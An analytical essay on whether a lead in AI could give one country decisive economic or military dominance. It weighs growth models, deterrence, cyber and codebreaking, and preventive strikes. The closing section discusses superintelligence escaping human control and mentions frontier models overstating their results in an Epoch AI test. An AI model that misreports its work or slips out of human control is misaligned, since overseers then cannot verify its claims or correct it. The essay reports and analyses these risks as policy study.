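Sytsma measures how far the leader is ahead of the follower in technology quality, deployment and hardware. Technology quality is how good a country's AI is, deployment is how much of its work AI does, and hardware is its stock of chips, data centres and electricity for running AI. Technology quality corresponds to the qualitative edge, hardware to industrial mass, and deployment to the wide use that Ding considers so important.

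Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. Once any head start has faded, the gaps in quality (Q), deployment (D) and hardware (H) change as follows, in slightly simplified symbols:

dQ/dt = λQ + βE

dD/dt = ρQ − cD − τ(D − H)

dH/dt = μY − wH

E is the deployment gap that the hardware can support, so it equals the smaller of D and H. The τ term applies only when D is larger than H. Y is the gap in income per person, which equals Q + E if investment responds quickly.

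A lead in quality shrinks as the follower copies it if λ is negative, and grows by itself through automated research if λ is positive. The lead also grows with use, because the leader learns from running AI on real work (β). Better AI gets more use (ρ), but the follower gradually adopts AI too (c), and a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ). The richer side can buy more hardware (μ), while the follower's own building erodes the leader's hardware lead (w).

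### Three ways for a lead to grow

A lead grows fastest when the technology improves itself. Any positive λ widens the gap, whatever values the other parameters take within the ranges Sytsma allows. At his highest λ, 0.5, Q doubles about every 17 months even without help from deployment. Because Q is a logarithm, each doubling squares the quality ratio. A leader whose AI was twice as good as its rival's would be four times ahead after 17 months, 16 times after 33 months and 256 times after 50.

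Learning from deployment can also widen the gap, even if λ is negative. The leader's AI gets more use, the experience improves it, and the improvement brings still more use. The gap keeps widening as long as the leader has spare hardware and βρ is greater than c|λ|. The second condition is easy to meet. If leads in quality and deployment both decay at 0.2 a year, β and ρ need to be only a little above 0.2, and Sytsma lets each go as high as 1. But growing deployment soon uses up the spare hardware.

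The leader then has to buy more, and the third way begins. Income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the AI, and better AI raises income. This loop widens the gap if βμ is greater than (w − μ) times the size of λ. Sytsma matches μ roughly to the share of GDP that a country puts into AI infrastructure, from 0.3 per cent, about what the world spends on cloud computing, to 10 per cent, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. If leads in quality and hardware decay at mid-range rates (0.15 and 0.235 a year), the loop needs these values of β:

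| Share of GDP put into AI infrastructure | β needed for the gap to widen |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 11.6 (above Sytsma's range) |
| 2% | 1.6 (above Sytsma's range) |
| 5% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.20 |

On these figures, the 2 per cent of American GDP that the largest technology firms are spending on computing clusters this year would not be enough to keep the loop going. But nobody has measured β, and the link between μ and GDP is loose, so the table is better evidence that the loop needs very heavy investment than of the exact amount.

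Sytsma also ran a version in which firms are slow to build the ordinary factories and offices that go with AI. Slow building delays a widening income gap but can't prevent one.

### 4,000 simulated contests

Few of these numbers are known, so Sytsma drew each at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. In each run, the leader pulled ahead of the follower in quality, deployment and hardware for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. This head start could make the leader at most about seven times as strong as the follower in each area. The extra help then faded, and the simulation continued to year 20.

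He counted the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. To get that far from a level start, the leader's income has to grow about 26 per cent a year faster than the follower's for 20 years. If the leader then put a tenth of its income into AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware every year. These are the results, averaged over fast and slow investment:

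| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22.0% | 35.7% | 42.3% |
| 6 months | 21.2% | 30.0% | 48.8% |
| 12 months | 20.3% | 28.6% | 51.1% |
| 24 months | 20.9% | 18.9% | 60.2% |

A longer head start makes divergence more severe but hardly more frequent. The strength of the feedback determines whether the gap widens, while the head start only determines how large the gap is when the feedback takes over. If this is right, governments that worry about being a few months ahead or behind should focus instead on the strength of the feedback.

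In the middle column's runs, the gap was still widening at year 20, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. Roughly half of all runs ended with one side overwhelmingly dominant, and most of the others ended with the two sides fairly close.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) involved self-improving technology. The hardware loop produced 80 (4 per cent), and learning from deployment alone produced two. Sytsma classified each run by what was driving it when it reached the hundredfold gap, so learning from deployment may have driven some of the 80 at first, before the leader ran short of hardware. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

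### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma then reran the hundredfold cases and let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower hampers the leader's research and hardware supply. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted, with self-improvement | Hundredfold gap averted, without it |
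|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it bought an average of 1.3 years against self-improving technology and 6.9 years against the other routes.

The poor result against self-improvement is largely due to the strength Sytsma assumed for the policy. Strong denial lowers λ by 0.06, and only about an eighth of the positive range lies below 0.06, so the policy could rarely turn a positive λ negative. A government that could halve the leader's research speed would do much better. The 92.8 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

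Sytsma's main advice is that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this fairly well for self-improvement, where strong denial averted about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. They support it less well for the hardware loop, where a follower that waited for a fivefold gap could still triple its chance of success by choosing strong denial over weak.

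It is also hard to see how China, the current follower, could carry out such a policy. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, and China's controls on minerals could slow construction of new American data centres but not shut down existing ones.

### How much comes from the assumptions?

Sytsma drew λ from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, so he assumed self-improving technology from the start in about 62 per cent of the runs. The shares in his results therefore can't be read as probabilities, and separating the two groups is more informative. About 78 per cent of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, about 5 per cent reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half ended with the gap closed.

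Someone who gave self-improvement a one-in-ten chance, but accepted the rest of the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent instead of 50 per cent. Evidence that AI already speeds up research doesn't settle how likely self-improvement is in the model's sense, because a faster leader may still be easy to copy.

The top of the range for λ also seems too high for the estimate behind it. Sytsma starts from software that doubles in efficiency every six months and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He counts half of the extra progress as relevant and assumes that a quarter of that stays out of the follower's reach, which gives extra growth of about 0.5 a year. This is a constant addition to the leader's growth, but λ multiplies the existing gap, so growth keeps accelerating. A leader whose AI was twice as good as the follower's would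 need nearly eight years to make it 100 times as good with a constant 0.5, but less than four with λ at 0.5.

The catch-up rates are also constant, but followers may try harder to copy when there is more to gain. Sytsma notes that fewer runs would then diverge. The rest would settle at a very large but finite gap.

#### AI that can do every job

In the main model, AI can replace people in any work. Forecasts that don't assume this are much lower. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, collects estimates of how much AI might raise GDP if it replaces labour only partly. The highest is 45 per cent after ten years. If the leader gained all of that and the follower nothing, the leader's GDP relative to the follower's would rise by 45 per cent. The same paper cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that output would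 grow 45 per cent a year if machines could do all human tasks. A hundredfold gap within 20 years would require something like the growth Hanson describes.

Sytsma replies to this objection in an appendix, where he lets people and AI be imperfect substitutes:

effective labour per person = (1 + Aᵋ)^(1/ε)

A is the amount of AI labour per person, and ε is 1 when AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing of a decisive advantage but doesn't necessarily prevent one. That is true if ε is positive. Suppose a country raises A from 100 to 10,000. Effective labour rises 99-fold if ε is 1 and 84-fold if ε is 0.5. If ε is −1, meaning the economy needs both human and AI labour, effective labour rises by only 1 per cent. Sytsma's appendix doesn't cover negative values of ε.

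Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think the economy is much closer to the negative case. They treat tasks as weak links, so unlimited output of some tasks is of little use while people still do the others slowly. In their growth model, calibrated to American data since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last tasks.

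Their history also favours breadth over quality. If American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their later productivity growth, even with the same improvements in the machines. (To find out which tasks were automated when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a method they themselves call heroic.)

This suggests that a country could be far ahead in AI for decades before its income rose far above other countries'. It doesn't refute Sytsma, who writes about AI that can do everything, and Jones and Tonetti agree that full automation could cause explosive growth.

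#### Allies, trade and reliable machines

Sytsma's two economies have no allies and do not trade goods. He grants in another appendix that trade could widen the gaps or narrow them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he cites, looks at the question more closely. It uses an equation in which larger economies grow faster:

Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y is total output, Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose two isolated economies have the same technology, but one starts 1.5 times as large as the other. If the smaller one's output would go to infinity in year 60, the larger one's would do so in year 40. Its greater initial size alone would make it three times as large as its rival by year 30.

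However, countries that trade with each other grow together, so the outcome depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would need more than half to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

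Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An AI might teach workers in German factories to build better robots, which Germany would then have. Forethought tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Companies that profit from exports would resist it.

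Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators intend and stays under control, and he says his results hold only if developers achieve this. The assumption probably leads him to overstate the leader's advantage, because the country that relies most on AI also has the most to lose from a fault that every copy shares.

### Mass against quality

The hardware loop is the model's clearest evidence that mass matters. It lets a leader entrench its position even while its technology leaks to the follower, although self-improvement does this faster. But none of the 4,000 runs compares an economy that has better AI with one that has more hardware, because the leader always starts level with or ahead of the follower in everything.

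The equations can still be used to compare the two. Suppose one country has better AI, its rival has twice as much hardware, and hardware limits what each can deploy. With mid-range values for the other parameters (β = 0.5, μ = 0.05 and w = 0.235), the country with better AI needs at least this large a lead in quality to win:

| Strength of self-improvement | Quality needed to beat twice the hardware |
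|---|---|
| None, and rivals copy slowly (λ = −0.1) | 5.4 times |
| Weak (λ = 0.1) | 2.7 times |
| Strong (λ = 0.4) | 1.7 times |

Hardware matters more here than in the research race based on Gan's square-root rule, where 1.4 times the ability was enough to offset twice the compute, because chips now produce income and experience as well as running experiments. Quality matters more as self-improvement gets stronger. Without self-improvement, the side with more hardware wins more easily but gains little from winning for a long time, since its lead, measured as a logarithm, takes about 33 years to double.

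The United States currently has both better models and about seven times as much compute, so it wouldn't have to choose between quality and mass. But *Decisive Economic Advantage* suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology widely could give it an advantage even without the best models. A simulation of the two economies in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) gives a similar result. The United States keeps a stable lead while AI assists people, but once AI produces things independently, growth depends on the number and ability of AI agents, and China is increasing both quickly.

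Both arguments depend on China having enough chips to run the agents. Sytsma represents hardware by a single number, although he acknowledges that chips, data centres and energy can each be the bottleneck. A single number can't show that China has a surplus of electricity but a shortage of chips.

His income gap is also measured per person, so it leaves out population. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If Americans became four times as rich per person as the Chinese, the two economies would be about the same size, and China could still pay for as many weapons or data centres as the United States.

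Time may matter more to China than its present shortage of chips. On the hardware route, the median time to a hundredfold gap is 14.5 years, which would be about 2041. China could have its own advanced lithography machines well before then. On the self-improvement route, it might not have them soon enough.

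## When could a narrow technical edge be decisive?

Even the fastest economic runaway in Sytsma's simulations took about three years, and a follower would see it coming. A new weapon or a mathematical discovery might upset the balance of power between two countries much sooner. Either would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage only if it let its owner dominate the whole world.

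Domination is far more than winning a battle or a market. Nvidia, for example, sells most of the world's AI chips but can't give orders to any government. The difference affects how much a country should fear coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if the winner doesn't achieve domination, the losers can still resist it, at least together, and may eventually catch up.

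A narrow technical edge could be decisive only if the conditions that let mass win the Second World War did not apply. A few units would have to be enough, or the side with more factories could respond by producing more. The country with the edge would have to use it before its rival had the same technology, and the rival would have to be unable to adapt or retaliate in time. The country would also have to be able to operate the technology reliably and be willing to accept the consequences of using it.

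The atomic bomb came closest to being a decisive technical edge, but it helped end a war that the Allies were already winning. Two bombs, dropped three days apart in August 1945, each destroyed a city, and Japan could not stop them or retaliate in kind. It announced its surrender within a week of the second, though historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Building the bombs also took a vast industry. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and spent most of its roughly $2 billion on plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium. The American monopoly lasted only until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it gave the United States nothing close to world domination. In those four years the United States had few bombs, never used one against the Soviet Union, and did not deter Stalin from blockading Berlin.

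### Hacking and codebreaking

Software doesn't have to be built in large numbers, because a program that breaks into one computer can break into every other computer with the same flaw. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans in the field. He warned of a "splendid first cyber strike" that would completely disable the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyber attack. Such a strike would still leave the victim with its missiles.

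James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects a cyberattack on command systems to do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow up by bombing the victim or overthrowing its government before engineers restored the systems. States can also keep those systems physically separate from other networks. Each side would also have to consider that the other might already be inside its computers, which makes any complicated operation riskier to start.

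Fearon makes an important exception for a country that could find every intruder in its own networks and disable its enemy's communications and sensors at the same moment. That country would gain a great deal in conventional fighting, at least for a while, which might be long enough to decide a landing on Taiwan. This would be a very serious edge, but not a decisive strategic advantage.

Codebreaking gave the Allies an edge that lasted for years, because German forces kept trusting their cipher machines. The nearest AI equivalent came to light on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies reported them to the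 US government, named no algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

An edge that consists of an idea can evidently appear very suddenly. The Los Alamos researchers imagined AI searching for codebreaking methods only a year earlier. But a second party can gain the same edge just as suddenly. Two companies made their discoveries within what they call "recent months". They are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether days or months separated the discoveries.

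The two companies work in the same country with similar tools, so the short gap between their discoveries is weaker evidence of how soon a Chinese developer would follow. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind and could find the same weaknesses once they reach the same level, they would do so some time in 2027, though the lag may be longer for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will be slower, and every rival now knows from the announcement that there is something to find.

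An intelligence agency that had made the discovery alone might have kept quiet and read other people's messages. New encryption would not protect anything it had already recorded. But reading an enemy's plans helps only a country with the forces to act on them, as the Allies had. The most important messages also have a defence that no AI can break. Fearon suggests printed tables of random codes, held only by the sender and receiver. If the codes are truly random, as long as the messages, and never reused, a codebreaker has no pattern to find.

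### Submarines, missiles and new weapons

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into domination. A country that can still destroy several of its attacker's cities after a first strike can make attacking it a terrible mistake, even if it would lose the war. To remove that threat, the country ahead in AI would need to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, stop whatever survived, or both.

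"Nearly all" is a demanding standard. Suppose the victim has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of the 100 survives |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

If the strike destroyed 99 per cent of launchers, missile defence that stopped nine in ten of the remaining missiles would raise the chance that none got through from 37 to 90 per cent. The attacker would still have a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Real launchers' chances of surviving are also linked, since one wrong assumption about how to track submarines could leave every submarine intact.

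Fearon adds that the attacker couldn't know its odds of success. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. An AI could simulate the attack, but it would have no real results to check the simulation against.

The sensors are more plausible than the complete operation. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes radar satellites that can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake on the surface, and laser satellites that could find even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because the satellites would reveal its position only temporarily. The radar satellites could also look for missile launchers on trucks.

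The target can adapt in many ways, such as adding decoys and moving its launchers at random. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. A perfect missile shield would encourage countries to find other ways to deliver nuclear warheads. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross oceans, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

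AI might also design weapons that nobody has thought of. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects suggestions from people who expect such weapons to be decisive, including tightly coordinated drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. Most of these would have to be manufactured. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need production lines, and then thousands of decisions about how an army should use it. Mitre likewise reads the history of military innovation as showing that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.

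A biological weapon could be an exception to the lesson that mass beats quality, because a pathogen makes its own copies. But it may also infect the attacker's population, so it is a poor tool for a government that wants to rule the world afterwards. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups, some of whom might not care about that risk.

### The first to automate research

Someone who expects AI to be decisive can accept all of this and reply that the winner would have AI that keeps producing inventions, not just one invention. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that one developer automates AI research first, and its lead widens until nobody can catch up. The developer then uses its far better AI to develop and run military technology, until it can disarm any opponent with little effort or risk. Finally, it forces all other AI programmes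 to stop, which makes its position permanent.

The first step has already produced one prediction that outsiders can check. Amadori and colleagues quote a 2023 investor pitch in which Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, followers are still only months behind. The gap has not opened on the schedule the pitch implied, though the wording leaves room for it to open later.

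Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how large a lead would have to be. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels. Racing makes sense if some level gives its owner power over everyone at the level below. But an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. A country would then need a very long lead, and reaching any particular level first would matter little. They also cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength will still depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so better AI may not produce those weapons quickly.

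Rivals would also respond, perhaps by stealing the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that companies will be able to prevent this soon. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five can hold off the best-resourced states. A rival that could not steal the model could sabotage the data centre or, in desperation, bomb it. The leader's chips would be easier to hit than a submarine, since a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide and impossible to move.

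Nuclear retaliation is the strongest of these limits, and North Korea shows how strong. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, which is a wider gap in total output than the hundredfold gap per person in Sytsma's worst cases. The United States also has better weapons of nearly every kind. Fearon observes that none of this has given it much ability to make the Kim family disarm, and he considers the regime quite secure against invasion. (Its ability to shell Seoul with ordinary artillery and missiles helps too.)

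Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict since then to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk for what is at stake. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, telling Rodriguez that even a country with a massive lead in AI can't fully impose its will as long as a rival can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

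### What a larger lead might buy

These replies assume that the obstacles will stay about as hard as they are now. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power is physically possible but has been too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, interceptors might cost $100,000 each, while a rival without good AI would still pay $1 million per missile. The leader could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit.

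The figures don't quite support the example, because Pimpale expects AI to cut costs about tenfold, and going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. Even that looks difficult, judging by the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by 50 to 70 per cent. For a tenfold cut, the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent.

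A large fall in costs is believable, and Pimpale is right that it wouldn't have to wait for better robots. He points out that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Most of the price covers development and testing, spread over few sales. Military versions of such equipment also carry heavy compliance costs.

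*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues more generally that nuclear weapons only give a lagging country time. The country could use that time to build forces that are harder to destroy, but without comparable AI it would not build them fast enough. No fixed list of countermeasures can fully answer this argument, because the leading country could keep working to defeat each new one. Fearon replies that if people may imagine a future AI with any ability at all, there is nothing left to discuss. He argues that some limits would remain, set by physics, the unpredictability of random choices, and the difficulty of getting large organisations to change.

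Pimpale's route to dominance still depends on mass. It needs dense constellations of satellites, drones to shadow every submarine and tens of thousands of interceptors. The edge in AI matters because it makes producing equipment in these quantities cheaper. A leader with superb designs but too few factories would have to wait for more to be built, and a rival that stole the designs might produce the equipment faster. China's manufacturing advantage would matter a lot in that case.

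It also takes time, during which the rival can see the satellites going up. Pimpale says the rival could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI, or negotiate. He thinks sabotage works only before the leader has trained the systems that matter, which gives the rival a reason to hurry.

### Striking first

A country may attack because it believes a rival's lead is about to become decisive, whether or not it is. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter of the same collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AI affect stability more than how close the technology really is. Expectations can change quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets in the week before the two companies explained themselves.

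Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to make this fear stabilising. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to wreck its project. The sabotage would range from covert tampering to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles.

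Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the arrangement is circular, because it works only if every important government already believes that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and that the others would act on that belief. If companies improved their security enough to defeat hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only option left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to delay progress without ending it, because it can't stop better algorithms and chips from spreading.

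A government may also not know when to act. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 left radioactive debris that American aircraft collected within days, but an AI training run that crosses a critical threshold may look like any other from outside. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see their rivals' progress and recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

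American analysts are already discussing strikes on Chinese data centres as a last resort. In September 2026, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了*, from the Chinese outlet 看看新闻全球眼, reported on a study by Jacob Stokes of CNAS. Stokes wants the Pentagon and other agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to strike the Chinese data centres that train and run AGI. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also calls a strike the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The Chinese headline attributed the idea to American anxiety. Planning for a strike is different from recommending one, but reading about the plans gives Beijing more reason to disperse its data centres and make plans of its own.

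Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge a preventive war over advanced AI unlikely in absolute terms. They find it relatively more likely that a country with AGI would attack to keep its monopoly than that a country without it would attack to prevent one. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the Americans make the advances first, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

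Belief in a decisive edge also changes how governments behave short of war. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. An article from the Lowy Institute calls the result a "suicide region", in which both governments know that a system is unsafe but launch it anyway because each fears the other will launch first.

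Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out these incentives as a game. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters:

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, as supporters of racing see it | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

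Supporters of racing argue that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from racing alone, because they doubt that it brings domination, and the payoff when both race, because of the added danger. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their own numbers, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race, especially if inspections and sanctions back up an agreement. That is plausible while neither government is racing at full speed, which they argue is the case now, but it becomes less plausible as more officials announce that the race has begun.

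A country can also make itself less tempting to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare responses to any AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. Mass would help with resilience even if it didn't help a country win the race. If a country's lead depends on a single enormous site, an attack could end that lead within hours. Having many data centres in different places reduces the loss when an enemy disables one.

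### Who would control the winning system?

A country gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it can control that AI. Amadori and colleagues identify control as the assumption that separates people who expect the winner to dominate from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control and leave no human winner. The two groups largely agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon.

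The faster a lead grows, the harder the AI is likely to be to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they learn less about making AI safe at each level of ability. An intelligence explosion, which is the most likely way to get a decisive lead, would shorten that time much further. They count the risk of losing control as a reason to doubt that any country would end up dominant, even if AI improves itself very quickly.

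The problem would be most acute in a disarming strike. No person could check a plan with thousands of untested steps, so a president would have to rely on the AI's own estimate that it would work. When frontier models overstated their results in Epoch AI's research test, people could check the work, but they could find out whether a disarming strike worked only by launching it.

Testing the system properly first would take time. A country with a six-month lead that spent six months on testing would lose the whole lead, unless its rival also stopped to test. If it skipped the tests, it would be risking its cities on a system it did not understand.
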